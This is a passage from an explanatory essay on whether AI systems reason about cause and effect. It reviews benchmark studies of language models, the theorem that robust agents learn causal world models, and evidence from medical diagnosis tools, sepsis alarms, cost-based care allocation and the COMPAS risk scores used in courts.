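| All ten types | 87% | 81% | 95% |

The collider questions have the easiest shortcut. A model that had learned the patterns in how the questions were generated should do very well on them, but GPT-5.5 was barely better than chance until it was allowed to reason. Counterfactuals with fixed rules, which involve no chance, resemble Pearl's puzzle about the two riflemen. The random forest did no better than guessing on these, while GPT-5.5 got 94% right when it reasoned. Some subtler pattern may have helped GPT-5.5, but the patterns that the forest used on other questions cannot explain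 this result.

The deletion tests also allow other explanations. Without its introduction, the alarm question still mentions the "mediation effect through wife" and still gives the probability that she sets the alarm depending on what her husband does. A careful reader could reconstruct the causal structure from that. Without the probabilities, a reader would still guess that setting an alarm makes it more likely to ring. In many CLadder questions, the effects run in the direction that common knowledge suggests, so a reader with that knowledge would score above 50%. Such a reader would be using causal knowledge without calculating anything, which is closer to Zečević and colleagues' parrot than to a model that has learned patterns in how the questions were generated.

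The strange effects of single words are harder to excuse. They appeared on a type of question on which GPT-5.2 scored 75% when it answered directly and 99% when it reasoned first. With a score of 99%, there can be few questions of this type that it usually gets wrong when it reasons. For an institution, this means that the same model can be erratic in one setting and reliable in another.

Models that answer the standard questions reliably may do worse when the questions change slightly, though. *RE-IMAGINE* added an assumption to CLadder questions, for example that the alarm has a 25% chance of ringing when nobody sets it, instead of 8%. The accuracy of the best models from three families fell by about 20 percentage points. Those models are now old, and they were told to answer only yes or no.

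### A second benchmark

Finally, Clarke and colleagues argue that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to other tests of causal reasoning. They gave models 1,200 questions from CounterBench, a newer set of counterfactual questions with abstract names. A system that could reason about causes should do well on both sets, but all the commercial models scored between 49% and 52% on CounterBench, about what guessing would give.

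The models were asked for a one-word answer, but letting them reason first made little difference to their scores. GPT-5.5 scored 52% without reasoning and 50% with it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49% and 52%.

The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79% on CounterBench. It does not represent cause and effect, so that score can't require causal reasoning, and CounterBench must also contain surface patterns. The result also makes it harder to explain the language models' CLadder scores by saying they learned the same patterns as the forest, because those patterns should have helped them on CounterBench as well. Clarke and colleagues accept that the models must be relying on something else.

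It is also odd that GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score almost the same, although they are years apart. When every model from weakest to strongest scores 50%, the cause may be the questions, the answer key or the way the models were prompted. A model that always gave the same answer would also score 50% if half of the correct answers were "yes". Language models have also scored above 90% on CounterBench questions when a procedure led them through the inference in steps. The 50% scores are a reason not to assume that CLadder scores generalize, but they don't show that the models lack counterfactual reasoning.

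Clarke and colleagues recommend that researchers keep a question generator secret, or at least compare language models with a simple program trained on the same questions. If the simple program does as well, the score is weak evidence of reasoning.

### Causal knowledge from text

Language models could be useful for causal analysis even if they were only "causal parrots" that repeat causal claims from their training text, because a model trained on experts' writing can suggest the assumptions that the analysis needs.

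In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues tested whether language models could tell cause from effect. They used the Tübingen pairs, a collection of about 100 pairs of quantities such as altitude and temperature. Conventional programs infer the cause from measurements of both quantities. The researchers gave the language models only the quantities' names, and GPT-4 picked the right direction for 97% of the pairs, well ahead of the programs that used the data.

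Zečević and colleagues reply that this is a test of memory, because the models never received the measurements and so did not infer anything from them. They also question the collection, whose makers don't guarantee that every answer is right. In one pair, the supposed cause is the week of the measurement and the effect is the protein content of a cow's milk.

Both sides can be right, because they care about different uses. A model that recalls that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous would have given a hospital analyzing old records the fact that those records obscured. But recall doesn't help with a new drug that nobody has written about, so the hospital needs a trial.

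*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026), a survey of this research, reports that GPT models show severe "causal hallucination", reporting a causal link between two events where there is none. One suggested reason is that, in the text that models learn from, writers often say that one event led to another but rarely say that two events were unrelated. Some models from the Qwen family make the opposite mistake and say that they lack information when the text contains enough. A court that asked a model whether a defendant's act caused an injury would want to know which of these mistakes the model tends to make.

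### What a robust decision-maker must know

The tests so far use a model's answers to questions to assess whether it has causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024) instead prove, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, that any system whose decisions stay good under a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, however it was trained.

The idea behind the proof can be shown with an umbrella. Suppose a woman decides before looking outside, and takes an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 50%. Now suppose someone can control the sky. He tells her that he will make it cloudy with probability q and clear otherwise, and that it never rains from a clear sky. If r is the chance that clouds bring rain, then

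chance of rain = q × r

If she always decides well, she starts taking the umbrella once q exceeds 0.5/r. Someone who sees her switch at q = 0.625 can work out how strongly clouds cause rain (r = 0.8) without asking her.

Next, the man offers to push down the needle of her barometer. Low readings usually come before rain, but moving the needle doesn't affect the weather, so she should ignore him. A program that had learned only that low readings and rain go together would take the umbrella. By trying enough such changes, an observer can work out all the causal relationships that matter to the decision.

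No system decides perfectly, so Richens and Everitt allow for some regret, which is the gap between the best achievable average payoff and the one the system gets. If the regret is small, the causal model recovered from the system's decisions is approximately correct, though it may omit weak causal links. Its error grows in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also show the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make good decisions under such changes.

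Their real-life example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment. She can't learn by making random decisions and watching what happens. To judge the patients' risks correctly, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. To do the same, a medical program would need similar knowledge, which the model in the pneumonia study lacked.

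The theorem has conditions:

- The system must cope with changes to every relevant factor in its environment, including factors that it cannot observe.
- It is told what has changed.
- The best decision has to depend on the environment, and a few finely balanced environments are exceptions.
- The decision itself must not change the environment, as with the umbrella.

The last condition would exclude most treatment and detention decisions, but Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved a version without it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related theorem about systems that pursue goals with many steps. The more steps there are in the goals such a system can reliably achieve, the more accurate its internal model of the world must be.

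None of these theorems shows that any existing language model has a causal model. They show that a language model would have one if it were robust enough, and a model whose answer changes when someone deletes "hard" from "hard-working" isn't robust enough. They also don't guarantee that training will produce the required knowledge. Richens and Everitt point out that no system can learn the causal structure from training data that leave it undetermined. But the theorems do remove one argument against machine learning, that a system trained only to get good results can't acquire a causal model. It can, because beyond a certain point it can't get good results without one.

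Some direct evidence suggests that a model trained to predict text can learn more than word patterns. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment with a small GPT model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It had seen only lists of moves, but researchers found a representation of the board in its internal activity. When they altered that representation, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even for positions that could not have occurred in its training. Othello has simple and complete rules, so the experiment shows only that such learning is possible.

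### New rules and new constructions

Testing Larson's claim about abduction requires a different kind of test, in which the hypothesis can't already be in the training data. The ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, come close. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after a change such as filling in every enclosed area. The solver has to guess the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the few examples always fit many possible rules.

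Language models did very badly on ARC-AGI for years, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December of that year a version of o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models, scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing time. The organizers later released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, on which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 85% in February 2026. The difficulty Larson described was where a hypothesis comes from when the data don't contain it. Although he could answer that inferring a rule from examples is still induction, these models now find such hypotheses most of the time.

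Mathematics in 2026 provided much stronger evidence. A finished proof is deductive, but someone first has to think of the object or idea that makes the deduction possible. That step resembles abduction because it involves reasoning backward from the desired result to something that would explain why it is true.

On October 6, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that a computer can check line by line. The conjecture had been one of the central open problems in theoretical computer science. It implies that for many optimization problems, finding solutions even slightly better than the standard approximations is intractable in general. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

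In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for finding a network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the least total weight that connects all its points. The algorithm runs in time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices, a combination researchers had sought for decades. The three wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859, appeared the same month and was also produced with AI.

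These results refute the strong form of Larson's conclusion. Systems built by machine learning have produced ideas that experts had looked for and not found, so either induction can lead to new hypotheses or these systems do more than induction. Larson's fourth step may still be true, in that nobody knows how to write a program for abduction, but developers did not need to because they could train the ability instead.

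A narrower claim still stands, because the proofs are not evidence about problems in which the relevant facts aren't given. A mathematician's problem is stated in full, and everything needed to solve it follows from the axioms. The clerk who wonders about Lee has to decide which facts are relevant, and the true explanation may involve something nobody has mentioned.

### Where nobody can check the answer

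In mathematics and ARC-AGI, people can also check whether an answer is right, which courts and employers often can't do with their decisions. Being able to check answers helps a model in at least two ways.

When answers can be checked, as in mathematics and code, developers can let a model attempt millions of problems and reinforce the reasoning that led to correct answers. They cannot do this for the question of whether a detained defendant would have kept his job if the judge had released him, because nobody learns the answer. They can use experts' opinions instead, but then the model learns to satisfy the experts, even where they are wrong.

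It helps again when people use the model. Suppose a model has only a 1% chance of finding a proof on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. In 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup> ≈ 99.3%

If a system produces 500 attempts at a proof and 1% are right, a program that checks proofs can discard the failures and keep one that works. Without a checker, the user has no way to choose among them, and one picked at random will probably be wrong. The public usually hears about the proof but not the failed attempts, so a solved conjecture shows that a system can produce a brilliant idea but not how often its first idea is right. That rate matters when a judge asks a system to explain a missed hearing, because the judge gets its first idea.

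ARC-AGI puzzles allow the same kind of checking on a small scale, because a solver can try a rule on the example grids before applying it to the test grid.

Results on open-ended questions are weaker so far. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models on what-if questions that require long written answers and involve one change with interacting consequences. It scored the answers on whether they gave a coherent chain of causes and covered the relevant outcomes. GPT-5.5 did best with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. Such scores depend on what the graders consider a good answer, and the six models did not include the newest ones.

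Zhao and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Yu and colleagues' (2025) evaluation of DeepSeek, GPT, Claude and other models. The models did very well on short passages with a simple causal structure, but their accuracy dropped sharply when they had to judge how strongly different causes had contributed to an event. That task is closer to what a court does when it divides the blame for an accident. Most tests draw on news, Wikipedia or invented examples, and few use patient records or legal cases.

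Whether a model's answer can be checked often depends on the question and on how much effort people make. If a model suggests that a defendant's letters went to the wrong address, a clerk can check by phone, and a wrong guess wastes a few minutes. In medicine, a later test or the course of the illness often shows whether a diagnosis was right. But if a model predicts that a defendant would flee if released and the judge orders detention, the defendant has no chance to flee, so nobody can check the prediction.

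## Health care

Researchers can check medical AI more closely than AI in courts or hiring because hospitals often learn how a case turned out. They have found widely used risk scores that worked much worse than their makers reported, and diagnostic systems that beat doctors on very hard cases.

### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It can kill within days, and early antibiotics improve the chance of survival. Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many US hospitals, added a model to that software to warn of sepsis early. The model scored patients throughout their stay, using data such as temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results. Epic had fitted it to about 405,000 patient visits in three health systems and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

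*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of only 0.63. The table shows what would have happened if the alarm had been set to go off at a score of 6, which is within the range Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
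|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The alarm missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Doctors had already started treating many of the flagged patients who had sepsis. Only 183 flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one the doctors had missed.

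A later Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues (2024) suggests why the model had looked better in development. The model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score from a patient's stay, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. With only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, the model did about as well as guessing. A doctor who orders a blood culture already suspects an infection, and her orders and treatments go into the record the model uses. The sepsis model had partly learned what doctors do, as had the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective.

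Epic replied that the 2021 study had not accounted for the tuning hospitals need to do before they use the model. In 2022 Epic released a revised version that relied less on antibiotic orders, and it advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

Another sepsis alarm, developed at Johns Hopkins University, has done better. Adams and colleagues (2022) followed it as it monitored about 590,000 patients in five hospitals. Among patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower if a doctor confirmed the alarm within three hours. The study adjusted for how ill the patients were, but it did not assign the quick responses at random. Doctors may have responded faster to patients with clearer symptoms, or on days when the ward was less busy.

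### Cost as a stand-in for need

Hospitals used a program sold by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, to choose patients for extra help, such as more nursing time and easier access to appointments. They wanted the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the program ranked people by how much it predicted their care would cost.

Cost depends on how much care people need and how much of it they get. Suppose two patients each need $10,000 worth of care, but one gets all of it and the other only 80%. Their costs are $10,000 and $8,000. If extra help goes to everyone with a predicted cost above $9,000, only the first patient qualifies. The second would have to need more than $11,250 worth of care to qualify.

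*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) reports this pattern among about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because Black patients had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. At the score that triggered automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers calculated that selecting equally sick people would have raised the share of enrolled patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

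The program did not use race as an input, and its cost forecasts were about equally accurate for both groups, so a check of its accuracy would have found nothing wrong. The mistake was to treat cost as a measure of need, which people had done despite their common sense. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. After the study appeared, New York State's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth and told it to stop using the program unless it could show that the program was free of racial bias.

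Even the count of chronic illnesses is a proxy for health, because people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. The true gap in health may therefore have been larger than the study measured. The count also doesn't show which patients would benefit most from the extra help.

Predictive models have a better record when their input contains the information needed and a later test can confirm the answer. In a Swedish trial, Lång and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast-cancer screening with or without AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the AI group, a program scored the images, then one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

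### Familiar patterns and unusual facts

Language models can describe sepsis and explain that cost is not the same as need, but it is less certain that they can recognize when a patient's case differs from the textbook description. Several medical benchmarks are designed to provoke what psychologists call the "Einstellung effect", the tendency to apply a familiar method even when it doesn't suit the problem.

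*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions. Many combine a familiar cue with a fact that makes it irrelevant. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which suggests a bleed in the brain, but the patient was born without a brain. Another concerns a blood-pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 recommended measuring the pressure on the patient's forehead with a special cuff, which does not exist. About half the questions include the option of seeking more information before acting.

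Five doctors averaged 66% on the test's 100 questions. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52%, and o1 got 48%. All the models date from around the end of 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how today's models would do. On 20 questions, most of the doctors were wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 reliably answered nine of those correctly. Kim and colleagues accept that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases in practice. They built the test to find weaknesses in models, and it can't measure how often those weaknesses would matter in a clinic.

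In a simpler test, reported in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answers to questions from a standard medical exam set with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of the questions. The medical facts had not changed, so a model that had worked out the original answer should still have been able to reject the other options.

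| Model | Original questions | After the replacement | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

The two reasoning models, at the top of the table, had the smallest drops. Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that models match patterns. But the new questions may be harder for people too, because choosing "none" requires confidence that every other option is wrong, while the original questions only require recognizing the best one. The study didn't test people, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the format.

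### One patient, two histories

The largest of these tests uses pairs of cases that differ in a decisive fact, like the paired tests of common sense. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built 5,383 pairs covering 49 diseases. Case 100473 is a 22-year-old man in North America with the following symptoms and history:

- He has a stabbing pain in the right side of his chest and in both breasts. It came on very suddenly, and he rates it 6 out of 10.
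- The pain does not spread, he can't locate it precisely, and it gets worse when he breathes in deeply.
- He is very short of breath, his heart is racing and his blood oxygen is low.
- He smokes, and he has not been abroad in the last four weeks.
- At least one of his relatives has had a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung.

In the first version, the man has had a collapsed lung himself, and the correct diagnosis is another one. The second version replaces his earlier collapsed lung with a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. Such clots can travel to the lungs, so the correct diagnosis becomes a pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking an artery in the lung. The relative's collapsed lung remains as a distraction. Chen and colleagues' example model diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

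A model falls into the trap when it gets the first version of a pair right and then repeats that diagnosis in the second version. Its trap rate is the share of pairs in which this happens, out of those in which it got the first version right.

| Model | First version right | Trap rate | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 11.0% |
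| Kimi K2 | 47.8% | 47.1% | 12.5% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 66.1% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 46.1% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 12.4% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 40.9% | 53.9% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.5% | 43.3% | 11.4% |

Out of every 100 pairs, GPT-5 got the first version right in about 54. On the second version of those 54 pairs, it repeated the first diagnosis in 28, switched to the right one in 16 and gave a third answer in 10. In more than a third of its errors, GPT-5 never mentioned the decisive fact in its written reasoning. Extra medical training did not help Baichuan-M2 or MedGemma avoid the traps.

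These models do very well on medical exams, so their low scores in the first column need an explanation. Chen and colleagues selected only artificial patients for whom two diseases had almost equal probabilities in the source collection. Even an excellent doctor might often choose the wrong disease in such cases. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96% of them, but the comparison includes no doctors' scores.

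Three models, including GPT-5, also helped choose the pairs. Chen and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of the models agreed that the second version pointed to the new diagnosis. So models could often confirm the right diagnosis when someone named it, even though they rarely reached it themselves. The models in the car-wash experiments had the same difficulty.

Chen and colleagues also built a system that makes a model list the evidence for and against each disease, look up facts that distinguish them and check what is missing. With this system, Qwen3-32B got both versions right in 24% of pairs, up from 12%, and its trap rate fell from 43% to 34%. Part of the gain came from practice on 853 cases made by the same method as the test.

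A real doctor would order a chest X-ray or a scan rather than diagnose the man from a list of facts. These tests would usually show whether he had a collapsed lung or a clot. A wrong first guess is most dangerous if it stops the doctor from looking further, so it matters whether models recommend further investigation when it is needed.

### Working through a whole case

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models step by step on 29 cases from a medical reference work. At each step, the model had to choose every correct option from a list. The steps included the differential diagnosis (the diseases that could explain the symptoms), the choice of tests, the final diagnosis and the treatment.

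The models were best at the final diagnosis and worst at the differential diagnosis, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions. An answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct disease and no wrong one, so a model that listed five of the six correct diseases failed, as did one that listed none. The models' overall accuracy, which evidently includes credit for partly correct answers, was between 81% and 90%. Question-level accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher for the final diagnosis than for the differential diagnosis.

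The study's main score also needs careful reading. Rao and colleagues plot a model's accuracy on five kinds of question as the corners of a pentagon and compare its area with that of a perfect one. If the accuracies are a₁ to a₅, this gives

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

A model that answers 90% of every kind of question correctly scores 0.81, because the formula multiplies accuracies together. Grok 4 scored highest, at 0.78, which corresponds to about 88% accuracy on each kind of question if it was equally good at all of them. The researchers left optional reasoning settings switched off, so some of these models can do better than they did in the study.

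In those cases, the model received each new set of findings automatically. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models that had to request findings. They wrote 20 difficult cases of blood cancer, each in three rounds: the first visit, the first week in hospital and the planning of long-term treatment. In each round, the models could request one piece of information at a time before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

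The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%, and the average was 56%. In the first two rounds, models obtained about 57% of the available information. In the third they obtained only 26%, and several requested just one or two items. They often didn't obtain the genetic results that determine which treatment a patient should get. Models that obtained more information scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. But a model with more medical knowledge might both request more information and interpret it better, so the correlation doesn't prove that requesting more would raise a given model's score.

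When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, its third-round diagnosis was still wrong or incomplete 66% of the time. The strongest models corrected most of their early errors, with Claude Opus 4.5 correcting all six and Claude Opus 4.6 correcting seven of eight. By the third round, a correct answer also had to name the exact subtype of the cancer, so many of the late errors were correct diagnoses that weren't specific enough.

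On a scoring system for doctors' clinical reasoning, 91% of the models' explanations scored as high quality, but a far smaller share of their diagnoses were correct. A doctor who judges a model's advice by the quality of its explanation could trust it too much. Braitsch and colleagues compare the models' mistakes with those of inexperienced doctors, but no doctors worked through these cases, and an average specialist might also have scored well below 100%.

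### Where models beat doctors

Microsoft compared its system, MAI-DxO, with doctors on the same skill and reported a very different result. MAI-DxO uses a language model to simulate a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, challenge one another and choose the next question or test. *Science* published the results in October 2026.

Microsoft's researchers turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a diagnostic game. The player gets a short summary of the patient, then asks questions or orders tests. A second language model holds the full case report and reveals only what the player asks for. Each test has a price, so the researchers could also measure what a diagnosis cost.

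Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of one set of cases, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). Doctors found it in 22% without reference materials and in 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of cases from US emergency admissions, the tool was right in 80% and doctors in 47%. The tool also spent less on tests than the doctors did, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

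The open-book comparison answers part of an earlier criticism. In the first version, which Microsoft published in 2025, 21 doctors got 20% of the cases right. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that these doctors could not use textbooks or consult colleagues, as they would in practice. Textbooks and the internet have now raised the doctors' score, but it is still less than half of the system's. The doctors still worked without colleagues and, as the technology site TechCrunch pointed out, they were generalists, while a hospital would send such cases to specialists or a team.

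The choice of cases matters as much as the choice of doctors. The journal publishes these cases because they are unusual, and all of them end in a diagnosis. In a general practice, most patients have something common or nothing serious, and a good doctor often has to decide not to investigate. A system could do very well on the 304 cases and still send too many healthy people for scans. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary work, which may be why the doctors did better on them.

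The contrast with the blood-cancer cases is smaller than it looks. Claude Opus 4.6's 68% and the doctors' 36% come from different cases and scoring rules, so the two studies don't contradict each other. MAI-DxO is also designed to prevent the mistakes that Braitsch and colleagues found, since one of its simulated doctors is assigned to challenge the leading diagnosis. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 did nearly as well without the panel of simulated doctors, but the tests it ordered cost about three times as much, so the panel helped mainly by choosing tests more carefully.

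Another study in *Science*, by Brodeur and colleagues at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced doctors using the records of 76 real emergency patients. All three read the same notes and suggested diagnoses, which other doctors graded without knowing their source. With only the information available when patients arrived, o1 was right or very close in about 67% of cases, and the two doctors in 55% and 50%. The gap narrowed as more information came in.

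Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a clot in the lung who improved and then got worse. The doctors suspected the medicine wasn't working. The model identified lupus, an immune disease that can inflame the heart, in the patient's history and correctly suggested it as the cause. A model that could only repeat the most common pattern would probably have attributed the decline to the clot.

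But the model worked from notes written by nurses and doctors who had already seen the patient and decided what to ask, examine and record. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for doctors, recommends treating such models as a source of second opinions until researchers have tested them on patients during their care. Beth Israel Deaconess is now working with Microsoft to test MAI-DxO in its emergency department, where the system will help decide which waiting patients are most urgent.

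### A second pair of eyes in Nairobi

A tool can improve doctors' decisions without improving patients' health, so trials in working clinics matter more than scores on old cases. Kim (2026), in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, reports on a tool that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi.

Penda and OpenAI published a first evaluation of the tool in 2025, covering about 39,800 visits to 15 clinics. They randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool, which warned them only when it found a possible mistake. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. When staff contacted patients later, 3.8% of that group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference small enough to be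 due to chance. Most primary care patients recover anyway, so even a very large study may not detect a benefit of this size.

### Doctor, AI or both

In Nairobi, the clinician made every decision. Emanuel and Khosla challenged that arrangement in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, in September 2026, arguing that AI alone may soon do better than a doctor and AI together.

A doctor using AI can draw on the system as well as her own knowledge, but she has to decide when to follow it. She improves on the system only if she is right more often than it is in the cases where she overrules it, and this gets harder as the system gets better.

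*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, half of them with the help of GPT-4, an older model. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it. The researchers had written careful instructions for GPT-4, while the doctors had no training in how to use it, so the way the doctors worded their questions may explain some of the gap between their scores with GPT-4 and its score alone.

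The American Medical Association disagreed with Emanuel and Khosla, drawing on research into what happens when patients use chatbots. In an experiment of this kind, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of a medical problem. The participants had to say what might be wrong and whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. When given the full descriptions directly, the language models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 35% of the time, and did no better than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home.

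Some participants left out important symptoms when describing the problem. Others got a correct suggestion from the model but did not recognize it as the best one. The models were GPT-4o and two others of its generation, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, the experiment shows a gap in the comparison between AI alone and AI with a doctor. In most studies where AI alone does better, somebody has already collected and organized the facts, which the patient must do if nobody else does.

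But the experiment does not show that a doctor should have the final say. A nurse could examine the patient and enter the findings, and the AI could make the diagnosis. Neither Goh and colleagues nor Bean and colleagues tested this arrangement. To settle the dispute, a trial would have to randomly assign real patients to a doctor, a doctor with AI, or AI with a trained person collecting the facts, and compare how the patients fared. Patients whom the AI sent home would need a quick way to reach a doctor, since some of its mistakes would be dangerous.

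### Which medical tasks the evidence limits

The evidence against predictive models is strongest where they trigger or withhold care based on a number that nobody has checked locally. A hospital should not rely on a sepsis alarm until it knows how many patients the alarm detects before its doctors do. A program that allocates help should predict patients' illness or, better, how much the help would benefit them, instead of using cost as a substitute. Both requirements still allow prediction, and the Swedish trial is a good reason to use it in breast-cancer screening.

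Given a good written record, the best language models can usefully suggest diagnoses that a doctor has missed, especially in rare and confusing cases, so the evidence no longer supports a general claim that language models cannot diagnose. Such a suggestion may save a life, and if it is wrong, the result may be only an unnecessary test. Checking a clinician's notes for mistakes is a similar task, and it reduced errors in Nairobi.

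The case for restraint is stronger when a model's output would end the search for more information about a patient. Ruling out a pulmonary embolism, sending a patient home and starting a toxic cancer treatment all depend on having gathered the right information, and models have often reached conclusions too soon. A chatbot's advice to stay at home therefore deserves less trust than its advice to see a doctor. A patient who stays at home may never have the examination that would reveal the mistake.

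## Courts and legal work

Courts and lawyers use AI for two main purposes. Predictive models estimate the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a crime, and language models help find, summarize, write and interpret legal texts.

### COMPAS and the Loomis ruling

COMPAS is a commercial program that courts in several US states have used in decisions about bail, sentences and parole. Its best-known scale rates the risk of a new offense from 1 to 10. But the available records contain arrests, which are only an indirect measure of crime. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two neighborhoods commit a new offense, and the police arrest 60% of the offenders in one and 40% in the other. The arrest rates are then 18% and 12%. A well-calibrated model of arrests would rate people in the first neighborhood as 50% riskier on average, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

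In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores at sentencing. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check the scores because the company kept its formula secret, and that the scores described a group of people and not him.

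The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016, finding that the judge had enough other reasons for it. It allowed courts to consider COMPAS but not to use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required a written warning with every score, stating among other things that the scores are based on group data and that some studies had raised questions about their treatment of minorities. The ruling is difficult to enforce because a judge who has read a score may not know what sentence she would have given without it.

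In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS's predictions of re-arrest with guesses by people recruited online. Twenty people judged each of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, using seven facts such as age, charge and earlier convictions. The majority view was right for 67% of defendants, and COMPAS was right for 65%. A formula using only age and the number of earlier convictions also reached 67%. A little under half of the defendants were arrested again, so guessing "no" every time would have been right for more than half.

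This is strong evidence that COMPAS's long questionnaire added little to its accuracy. It is weaker evidence that people predict as well as formulas do, because Dressel and Farid told participants after every answer whether it was right. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and got nearly the same result, but statistical models predicted better than people on three other sets of records. The gap was especially large when participants, like judges who get very little feedback, were not told whether their answers were right.

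### Outcomes that nobody observes

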